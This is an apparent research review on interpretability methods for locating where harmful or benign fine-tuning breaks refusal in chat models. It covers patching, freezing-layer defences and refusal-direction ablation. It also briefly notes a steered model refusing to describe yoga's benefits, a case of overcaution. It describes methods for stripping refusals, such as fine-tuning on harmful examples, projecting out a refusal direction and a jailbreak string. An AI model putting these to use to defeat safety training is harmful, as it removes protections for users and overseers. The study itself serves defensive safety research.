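The 96.9% doesn't support that conclusion. After the last layer L, only two steps remain, a normalisation and a multiplication by the output matrix W:

logits = W · norm(h_L)

The model computes the next token from the activation h_L at that position alone, by applying the normalisation and then W. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, copying h_L from the donor to the receiver would therefore have given exactly 100% recovery, wherever the damage began. The missing 3.1% presumably comes from changes to the normalisation and W.

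To see which patches would be informative, suppose fine-tuning changed only one layer of a 32-layer network, and the patch copies the full state at every position.

| State copied after | Damage in layer 2 | Damage in layer 16 | Damage in layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 24 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 31 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

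Recovery at layer 32 is the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish them. To show that the last layer does the damage, a study needs to restore the aligned activation at layer 31 and find that safety still does not recover, because the last layer turns that aligned input into an unsafe output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same property with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The circuit can't work without the head, but restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize" because that output was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

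Guo and colleagues found less recovery at earlier layers, but this doesn't establish that safety was lost near the end of the network, because they patched only one position. After a patch in a middle layer, the remaining attention blocks still bring in fine-tuned information from the prompt. Fewer blocks remain as the patch moves deeper, and none remain after the last layer, so recovery could rise with depth even if the damage were early. A large jump in recovery between layers 31 and 32 would be better evidence of late damage, especially if the state were copied at every position.

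A more direct way to test late layers is to hold their weights fixed and change the state they receive. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, did this with five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, at the first token on which the two models disagreed. Swapping in the tuned model's later layers, from about 60% of the depth upwards, moved the margin towards the tuned model's token by 0.76 logits when those layers received the base model's state and by 2.44 logits when they received the tuned model's state. The difference between the two shrank when Zhou swapped fewer layers, but it was still 0.34 logits with only the final block swapped.

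A change in the late layers can also have an effect that is almost independent of the earlier layers. In a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers added 3.43 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.28 when run on their own model's state. Guo and colleagues' last-layer patch can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it replaces the result of the late computation along with everything that fed into it.

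### Curvature and quick recovery

Guo and colleagues have two other kinds of evidence that don't depend on patching. One concerns how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights they computed

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ, with g_i = ∇ log p(refusal_i | prompt_i)

where the gradient g_i shows how changing the weights would change the probability of a fixed refusal. The largest eigenvalue of F is the *curvature* along the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning, it rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last MLP block, while it fell in the middle layers. The same measurement on science questions showed a rise of only about 1.2-fold in the last layer.

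Part of that rise could result from lost refusal. The gradient of a fixed answer's log-probability grows as the answer becomes less likely. With only two possible tokens, the gradient with respect to the refusal token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared gradient grows from 0.0001 to 0.25, or 2,500-fold, whichever layer caused the fall. The science answers stayed mostly correct (accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%), so their gradients would be expected to grow less.

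The same effect could also help explain why extra refusal training lowered the curvature about a hundredfold across most layers. Guo and colleagues measured the curvature on prompts from that training set, and the model had just learned to produce the refusals to those prompts with high probability.

Larger gradients at the output don't fully explain the result, because they would tend to raise the curvature in the middle layers too, and there it fell. The contrast between late and middle layers is therefore a real finding. It shows that refusal became more sensitive to changes in the last layers' weights, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning's changes to those weights caused the loss of safety.

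The other evidence is that refusal returns easily. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000 refusal examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on 256. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

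These results count against the idea that fine-tuning erased what the model needs in order to refuse, which agrees with the probing evidence. They don't locate the damage, because every layer processes the added phrase and the safety examples could have repaired any layer. It would also help to know whether the same ten examples can teach refusal to a model that never had safety training. If so, quick recovery would be weak evidence that anything had survived. The benchmarks that Guo and colleagues used to check for side effects mostly test knowledge and reading, so a model that refuses too many harmless requests could still pass them.

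### A transition depth on six models

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026) treats last-layer recovery as the ceiling, the most that any patch can be expected to restore, and the fine-tuned model with no patch as the floor. The researchers then looked for the *transition depth*, the shallowest measured layer at which a lockstep patch restored at least half as many refusals as the last-layer patch.

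Researchers fine-tuned six chat models from four families on 5 to 100 harmful examples. An answer counted as a refusal if it was coherent and its opening matched a phrase on a list of refusal phrases. At 100 examples, the refusal rate fell from above 90% to almost zero in every model.

Recovery rose sharply between layers 12 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting from 0. A patch after layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of prompts, while a patch after layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, against a ceiling of 92% to 96%. Copying the aligned model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt left refusal near the floor, so a state doesn't cause refusal merely because it comes from the aligned model.

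The step is much more informative than the ceiling, because it compares two composite models. The model complies when layers up to 12 are aligned and those above are fine-tuned, but refuses when the aligned layers extend up to 15. So in this model, the changes in layers 13 and above are enough to break refusal, but those in layers 16 and above are not enough without at least some of the changes in layers 13 to 15. The comparison leaves open whether the changes in layers 0 to 12 could also have broken refusal on their own.

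The step may look abrupt partly because the scoring is yes-or-no. Llama's transition stayed at layer 15 when the threshold moved from half of the ceiling to a quarter or three quarters, but that check uses the same yes-or-no refusal judgements. Measuring a logit margin could show whether recovery builds up gradually before the answers change.

The depth also varies with the number of harmful training examples. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest number that broke refusal. In Llama, it was at layer 12 after five examples. After 100, it was at layer 17 on average in one set of runs and at layer 15 in another.

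In Llama, inserting an aligned state about halfway up the network restored most refusals, even though every later layer kept its fine-tuned weights. This result is relevant to Guo and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, because they trained on benign data and changed all the weights, while these attacks used harmful data and small low-rank updates. Applying lockstep patching to their models would test the account directly.

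In the six damaged models, frozen probes still ranked a harmful prompt above a benign one 75% to 99.5% of the time. Most of this separation comes from pre-training, since new probes fitted to three base models scored 91% to 94%, compared with 95% to 98% for their aligned versions. A classifier given only the words in the prompts reached about 84%.

### Freezing the layers that restored refusal

If an aligned state at layer 15 restores refusal, protecting the layers up to that depth might preserve it. An existing defence freezes layers that earlier work linked to safety. To test the idea, the researchers froze each model from the first layer to roughly its transition depth, repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, and measured the transition again. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, separately judged whether the answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three runs per model.

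| Model (layers) | Frozen | Transition, none frozen | Transition after freezing | Unsafe, none frozen | Unsafe after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B (32) | 0–15 | 15 | 17 | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B (32) | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B (40) | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48) | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 | 92–98% | 65–84% |
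| Yi-1.5-9B (48) | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusal still fell to almost zero in all six models. But the answers became less harmful, especially in OLMo-2-13B, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network did little to reduce harmfulness. Many of the new safe answers contained no standard refusal phrase. When asked for a program to steal data from a company, for example, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical". Measuring only refusals would have missed this partial protection.

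The shift in the transition also needs careful interpretation, because the two models are identical in the frozen layers. Patching there changes nothing, so the transition has to lie above the boundary. In Tulu and OLMo-2-7B it appeared only two layers above, which is little evidence of a new mechanism. Llama is the clear case, because recovery stayed near zero for several layers above the boundary and the transition came about ten layers above it.

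The researchers also moved the boundary in Llama by freezing layers. The transition moved far only when the frozen layers included its original position. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, it stayed at layer 15 in all three runs, and with layers 0 to 11 frozen, it was at 15 or 18. Freezing up to layer 17 moved it to 27 or 28, and freezing up to layer 23 moved it to 29 or 30.

Patching in the other direction supports this. The researchers took states from the attacked Llama whose layers 0 to 17 were frozen and copied them into the aligned model. Copying the state after layer 28 reduced refusal from at least 93% to zero. A state from a model with comparable benign fine-tuning left refusal at 78% to 85%, so copying from a fine-tuned model does not by itself explain the drop to zero. A patch at layer 31, the last layer, again transfers a finished decision, so the layer 28 result is more useful.

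Freezing the lower layers helped four models when fine-tuning used fewer harmful examples. After five examples, Llama refused 91% to 96% of harmful prompts with its lower layers frozen and at most 5% with nothing frozen. It refused only 16% to 24% when the same number of upper layers were frozen instead, so the location mattered. OLMo-2-7B kept almost all its refusals after 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept some. In Yi, freezing the lower or upper layers worked about equally well, so the result doesn't show where safety was lost. Attacks on OLMo-2-13B with few harmful examples failed even with nothing frozen.

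In Llama, the protection was gone by 25 examples. The layers that patching identified therefore mattered to the attack when there was little harmful data, but with more data the attack succeeded without changing them.

### The route taken and the routes available

In the unrestricted attack on Llama, fine-tuning also changed layers 18 to 31, but those changes couldn't break refusal when the layers received an aligned state. When training could change only those layers, it broke refusal through them. As the researchers froze more layers, the whole update shrank to 55% of its unrestricted size, but the average change in each weight matrix still being trained grew to 1.57 times its unrestricted size.

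Patching a fine-tuned model provides evidence about how that particular training run broke refusal. Freezing layers and training again tests whether training can break refusal another way. The second experiment produces a new model with new internal changes, so the original patching result can be correct even if freezing fails to preserve refusal.

Fine-tuning seems able to break refusal in many ways. When the researchers trained only the bottom four layers, refusal fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and 50% to 95% of answers were unsafe. Training only the top four layers broke refusal in five models, but in three of those at most 28% of answers were unsafe. So two ways of removing refusals can differ in how much harmful help the model then gives.

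The precedent comes from research on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural assumption that the best place to change a fact is the layer where the model stores it. The researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of patching within one model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the language model GPT-J assigned 92.3% probability to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings reduced this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time to find which ones could bring the answer back.

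Hase and colleagues compared these tracing results with the success of ROME on 652 facts. ROME edits one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

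ROME may work too well for this test. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and in every combination tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit in one layer may override information that the model normally builds up elsewhere. They still consider tracing valid evidence of where the original model carries the fact, but treat the choice of where to edit as a separate question. Likewise, a repair that works at layer 20 isn't evidence that fine-tuning damaged safety there. A defence also needs its own test against training that can adapt to it.

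### Where a signal passes and where training wrote it

Confusing these questions can make a behaviour look more localised than it is. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The score was the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model raised the score most in the middle of the 16 layers, and Chaudhury placed most of the effect at layer 8. Copying random noise, or the base model's own activations, had almost no effect.

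However, copying base activations into the tuned model changed little. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment information flows in one direction, from the tuned model's middle layers to the base model's output. But if the patch replaced the full state, as described, it removed everything tuning had contributed up to that layer. In that case, the tuned model's later layers could produce the preference from the base model's state, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism confined to layer 8.

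The weak effects in late layers are also puzzling. A full patch at the last layer should give the base model almost exactly the tuned model's score. If that patch barely changed the base model's score, the two models scored similarly to begin with, and the larger effect at layer 8 moved the patched model's score beyond the tuned model's. Comparing the patched score with both unpatched scores, as in Guo and colleagues' formula, would show whether this happened.

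Chaudhury also used a sparse regression to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, but it was negative (−0.18), so larger distances there went with smaller gains from patching. The study used one pair of models and 80 examples, so it is best read as a reason to look for localisation in larger models.

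In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy weights instead of activations. They worry that a component may look important in activation patching only because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. They give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same input, and copy the tuned weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron into the base model. The copied weights have to work with what the base model's earlier layers supply, whereas a copied activation would bring the results of earlier tuned layers with it.

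They score the copy by how much of the gap between the models it closes on an internal measure. This measure is the similarity between a middle-to-late layer's activation and a direction associated with following the instruction. Adding that direction to the base model had recovered part of the tuned model's behaviour, which gives some support for using the measure, but it reflects what the model writes only indirectly.

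In Llama-3.2-3B, on instructions to answer in capital letters, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only the heads recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

Sun and colleagues then traced which neurons fed into the 20 heads that activation patching had ranked highest. For an average head, weight patching had also found about half of those neurons. Across six kinds of instruction, the average overlap was 35%. This is consistent with early neurons introducing the signal and middle heads passing it on, like the head in the earlier invented example that only relayed a weakened refusal signal.

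These experiments tested instruction following, so they don't show that lost refusal has the same structure, but the method could be applied to refusal directly. Lockstep patching in effect replaces every layer up to a chosen depth with its aligned version. On Llama, the next step would be to copy only the aligned weights of layers 13 to 15 back into the fine-tuned model. If refusal returned, the changes in those three layers would be necessary for the damage in that model. If it didn't, the changes in other layers could sustain the damage without them. Copying the fine-tuned weights of the same three layers into the aligned model would show whether they could cause the damage on their own.

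## Can components be tested one at a time?

Patching a single attention head measures how much the output changes when only that head changes. The measured effect can be close to zero for a head that normally contributes most to the output, because other heads may compensate. It can also be large for a head that matters only in combination with others. The best-studied example comes from a small language model on a task unrelated to safety.

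### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They scored the model by its logit for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 across many such sentences. They found 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

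Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by disabling the three they had found all at once, replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now writing the name. They labelled the eight with the most direct influence *backup name movers*, and suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

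Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backups take over from the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference on the paper's prompts from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so the backups' response did sustain the behaviour. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

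Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement of a single component in the intact model is guaranteed to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Suppose a refusal score is the larger of two signals, with strengths 4 and 3. Removing the weaker signal doesn't change the score, and removing the stronger one lowers it by only 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 4.

One solution is to measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then rank heads by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher must already know which heads are the main ones. For other mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

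Backups may already be active before the main component is ablated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal values towards their values for the opposite answer, and measured the response of 81 directions later in the network. The contributions of 68 directions changed roughly in proportion to the step, and 52 of these counteracted the shift. Many of those 52 already opposed the verdict in the intact model, so weakening the main signal reduced their opposition rather than activating a dormant backup.

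This covers only one task with a one-word answer, but it matters in practice because the amount of compensation depends on how far the intervention moves the component, and standard ablations set that distance more or less arbitrarily. Cross-model patching has an advantage because it uses values that actually occur in the two models.

Compensation may also affect searches for the components behind refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that drive refusal of harmful text in ten models that accept both images and text. To expose backup neurons, they fixed the neurons they had found at their average values on safe requests, then searched again, for up to three rounds. They found about 88 neurons per model, and fixing all of them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. Since these models normally refuse most harmful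 requests, they must still have refused many of them. The study didn't involve fine-tuning, but a search for what fine-tuning changed could use the same procedure.

### Inserting and removing give different rankings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues returned to the GPT-2 circuit and compared two ways of testing a head. They paired each normal prompt with a corrupted one containing three unrelated names. Inserting a head's normal output into the corrupted run measures its pure indirect effect. Replacing the head's output in the normal run with its corrupted value measures the total indirect effect, which differs from the pure effect by the interaction between the head's output and the rest of the run.

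| Head | Role | Effect of inserting | Effect of removing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |

Of all 144 heads, head 9.9 has the largest effect when measured by insertion but only the twelfth largest when measured by removal. Removing head 9.6 slightly improves the answer. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by insertion, but between 15 and 128 by removal.

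Ranking by the pure effect doesn't solve the problem, because it misses other heads. A head that helps detect a repeated name has little effect when a researcher inserts its output alone into a prompt with no repeated name, since the other heads it works with are not contributing. Removal ranks all nine heads that contribute to this detection among the top 26, while insertion ranks only one of them that high.

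The disagreement between the two rankings depends on the prompts. On a test of subject–verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the name task it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. The correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the name task and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task about completing years.

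Closely matched prompts therefore make the choice of method less important, but they can hide part of the mechanism. For example, swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts. Head 5.5, which ranked second by removal with unrelated names, then drops out of the top 26.

### What keeps interaction small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the patched component's output, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers turn the resulting residual stream into the measured output. Then

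INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, so the interaction is zero if the later computation is a straight-line function in that region. It is also zero if either the component or its bypass doesn't change.

Suppose the output is a single number, (m + b)², where m comes from the component and b from the bypass. If m changes by δ_m and b by δ_b, the interaction is exactly 2δ_mδ_b, so doubling both changes quadruples it.

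The formula also gives a reason to distrust some benchmarks. Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component, so a method can do well on them without accounting for interaction.

### Groups add further terms

Researchers usually measure components one by one and assemble the highest-ranked ones into a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of the individual removal effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components, so a set of 26 heads has about 67 million interaction terms.

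Testing components one at a time can understate their combined effect, even when there are only two. On the year-completion task, removing one early MLP block lowered GPT-2's score by 0.374, and removing only the next one lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

Removing a larger group of components can do less damage than removing a smaller one. On the name task, removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is missing, so removing them too reverses part of the drop.

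A head's overall interaction doesn't show which heads it interacts with either. Three of the backups have negative interaction, as expected of a substitute, yet their effects hardly change when the name movers are removed. Head 10.2 has little overall interaction (−0.07), but its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 after the same removal. Only an experiment that changes both the backups and the name movers can show how they depend on each other.

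### What single patches cannot reach

A second weakness of patching one component at a time is that some combinations of internal states never occur, so researchers can't tell from the results what the model would do in them (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*).

Suppose component A feeds component B, and a single number describes the output of each. Both numbers, a and b, are 0 in the unpatched run, and if A changes, B recomputes to b = a. Patching A then produces only states with b = a, while patching B produces only states with a = 0. Now compare two possible rules for the model's output y:

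y = 2a + 3b

y = 2a + 3b + 5a(b − a)

The extra term is zero in every state that a single patch can reach, so single-patch data cannot distinguish the two rules. But if a researcher sets a to 1 while holding b at 0, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives −3.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much can stay hidden in this way if straight-line functions connect the components and the output is a cubic polynomial in their values. With k components, patching one component at a time determines at most 1 + 3k independent combinations of the polynomial's coefficients.

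| Components | Coefficients | Combinations determined | Share left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

The last column gives a share of the dimensions of the space of possible rules. It is not the probability that a circuit analysis is wrong, because the hidden terms may be zero in a real model.

Real connections are also not straight lines, which helps when testing components one at a time. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches never left a cubic term completely hidden, but often gave weak evidence of it. In 171 of the runs, the term identified by the straight-line theory had a mean square more than ten times larger in states from joint patches than in states from single patches.

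### A test with four runs

Fortunately, a researcher who wants to know whether B's effect stays the same after A changes can test it directly. Let Y(u,v) be the output with A set to u and B set to v, and let 0 stand for a component's original output. Kadu and colleagues compute

T = Y(u,v) − Y(u,0) − Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)

The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed, and the last two subtract B's effect with A in its original state. If T is zero, the effect measured with A in its original state still holds after A has changed. Ordinary patching does not measure Y(u,v) or Y(u,0), because B recomputes when only A is patched.

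They applied the test to the GPT-2 name circuit, with the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name as A and the name movers as B. In the median run, T had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Some states deviated more, and the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%.

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts built from eight templates and met both of its criteria for a small T for every template. One criterion required T to stay below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. This is looser than it sounds, because the full range in the first experiment was typically about 6.5 times the typical effect. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their T values were too close to numerical noise.

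Single effects did carry over in this case, even though Vaidyanathan and colleagues found strong interactions in the same circuit. The results are compatible because the experiments allowed different things to change. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output, so they tested only whether the two heads' outputs add up in the later computation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed head 8.6, later heads could change what they wrote, and the harmful effect of one of them, head 10.7, halved from −1.25 to −0.62. Much of the dependence between heads may therefore come from earlier heads changing what later heads write, and less from how their outputs combine.

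### Two models instead of two prompts

None of these experiments tested how fine-tuning weakens refusal, so what they imply for lost safety is an inference. Similar prompts keep interaction small only because they produce similar activations in one model. The aligned and fine-tuned models receive the same prompt, but their activations can still differ because fine-tuning can change every layer. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusal, fine-tuning had moved the activations a long way.

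The later layers differ too, so the formula above no longer covers the whole interaction. Write Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ for the later computation in the aligned and fine-tuned models, h₀ and h₁ for the mediator's two values, and r₀ and r₁ for everything that bypasses it. Then

INT = [Ψ₁(r₁ + h₁) − Ψ₁(r₁ + h₀)] − [Ψ₀(r₀ + h₁) − Ψ₀(r₀ + h₀)]

Swapping a component between the aligned and fine-tuned models can have substantially different effects in each direction, even if every step is linear. Suppose refusal depends on a single signal, and fine-tuning weakens that signal from 4 to 2 and halves the weight that later layers give it, from 1 to 0.5. Inserting the weak signal into the aligned model lowers its refusal score by 2 points, but restoring the strong signal in the fine-tuned model raises its score by only 1.

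Copying the complete residual stream removes the bypass but not this second source of interaction. The interaction can be large even when the weight update is small, because it depends on how much the update changes the activations and the later layers' response to them.

### The check for a safety study

A safety study can run the same test on two candidate components, such as an attention head in layer 12 and an MLP block in layer 20. The researcher first records both components' outputs in each model on the same harmful prompts. The researcher then runs the fine-tuned model four times, setting the two components to a different combination of recorded outputs each time. These invented figures show the resulting harmful compliance.

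| | MLP output from the fine-tuned model | MLP output from the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Head output from the fine-tuned model | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Head output from the aligned model | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Restoring the head alone lowers harmful compliance from 60% to 55%, and restoring the MLP alone lowers it to 50%. Restoring both lowers it to 10%, but a search that tests one component at a time might miss both because their separate effects are small. Here T = 0.10 − 0.55 − 0.50 + 0.60 = −0.35, so restoring the MLP lowers compliance by 35 percentage points more when the head has also been restored to its aligned output.

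Running the same four combinations in the aligned model would show whether both changes are also needed to break refusal there. In a fifth run, the researcher can restore the head in the fine-tuned model and let the MLP recompute. The difference between this run and the one with the MLP held fixed shows how much of the head's effect passes through the MLP.

If the second component is the complete residual stream at a later layer, fixing it blocks all of the first component's effects, so T is zero whatever the mechanism. To compare whole layers, the researcher should swap blocks of weights instead. Recorded outputs don't cover a new reply, so scoring the refusal margin at the first token or the probability of a fixed reply is safer. The study should also report the spread of T across prompts and repeat some runs to measure numerical noise.

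Testing every pair soon takes many runs, since 20 candidates make 190 pairs, and it still misses effects that need three changes at once. As a first step that takes fewer runs, the researcher can use the idea behind Gong and colleagues' method: restore the strongest candidate in the fine-tuned model, measure all the others again, and use the four-run test on those whose effects have changed most.

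## What does adding or removing a direction prove?

Patching replaces everything that a layer or component writes, while steering and projection change only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Steering and projection can show that a direction controls a behaviour. They do not by themselves show that fine-tuning weakens a refusal signal, because the experimenter decides how far to push the activations, and fine-tuning may not have changed them in a similar way.

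### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which gave a candidate direction for each layer and each position in the template after the instruction. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

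Projecting this direction out of the residual stream made the models answer harmful instructions that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction mediates refusal and is both necessary and sufficient for it. Their claim is about prompts, not fine-tuning. The treatment is the harmfulness of the instruction, the mediator is the activation's component along the direction, and the outcome is refusal. Adding the direction tests this claim fairly well, because the added vector is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It therefore shifts the activations on a harmless prompt about as far as real harmfulness would, although they added it at every token position after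 measuring it at only one. Removing the direction is a weaker test, because it sets the component to zero, which may not be the value harmless instructions produce.

They also looked at a meaningless-looking string that stops a small Qwen model from refusing. When they appended it to prompts, the component fell to about the level of harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length left it high. Fine-tuning might have a similar effect, but this result is a correlation from one string and one model.

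Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" and leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger.

### Several directions and two concepts

Later work found that other directions also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions directly instead of subtracting averages. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A cone contains every mixture, with no negative weights, of a few perpendicular directions. Mixtures drawn from these cones generally controlled refusal too, though less dependably as the number of dimensions grew.

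Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute their output from what remains. They therefore looked for pairs in which removing either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-of-means direction. Because the search trained every direction towards the same set of target answers, the mechanisms behind them may be less distinct than these results suggest.

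A study of fine-tuning that follows only one refusal direction could therefore miss the change that matters, or follow the wrong concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* takes a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the template. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions. To tell them apart, the researchers appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

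The answer "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement, because a general push towards refusing would have favoured "No". For the same reason, the "No" that followed the refusal direction is ambiguous. The model's judgement may not have changed, or the direction may just promote words that often begin a refusal. The paper's researchers accept this second possibility in a discussion of the paper.

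A difference of means can also pick up an incidental feature of the dataset. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained where prompts fell along the direction. Of the harmful instructions, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction may have tracked punctuation more than harm.

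### Setting the direction to the other model's value

Suppose a direction does control refusal. To show that fine-tuning weakened refusal through it, researchers have to set the activation's component along that direction to the value it has in the other model. In an invented example, this component averages 10 on harmful prompts in the aligned model and 8 in the fine-tuned model. The table gives harmful compliance when a researcher sets the component to various values.

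| Component set to | Aligned model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (projection) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 8 (value after fine-tuning) | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 10 (value before fine-tuning) | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 20 (strong steering) | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Projecting out the refusal direction raises the aligned model's compliance from 2% to 95%, and strong steering repairs the fine-tuned model almost completely. Yet the direction carries only between 3% and 9% of the damage from fine-tuning. The total effect of fine-tuning is 0.58, while the pure indirect effect is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 and the total indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. A researcher with only the projection and steering results could easily conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the refusal direction.

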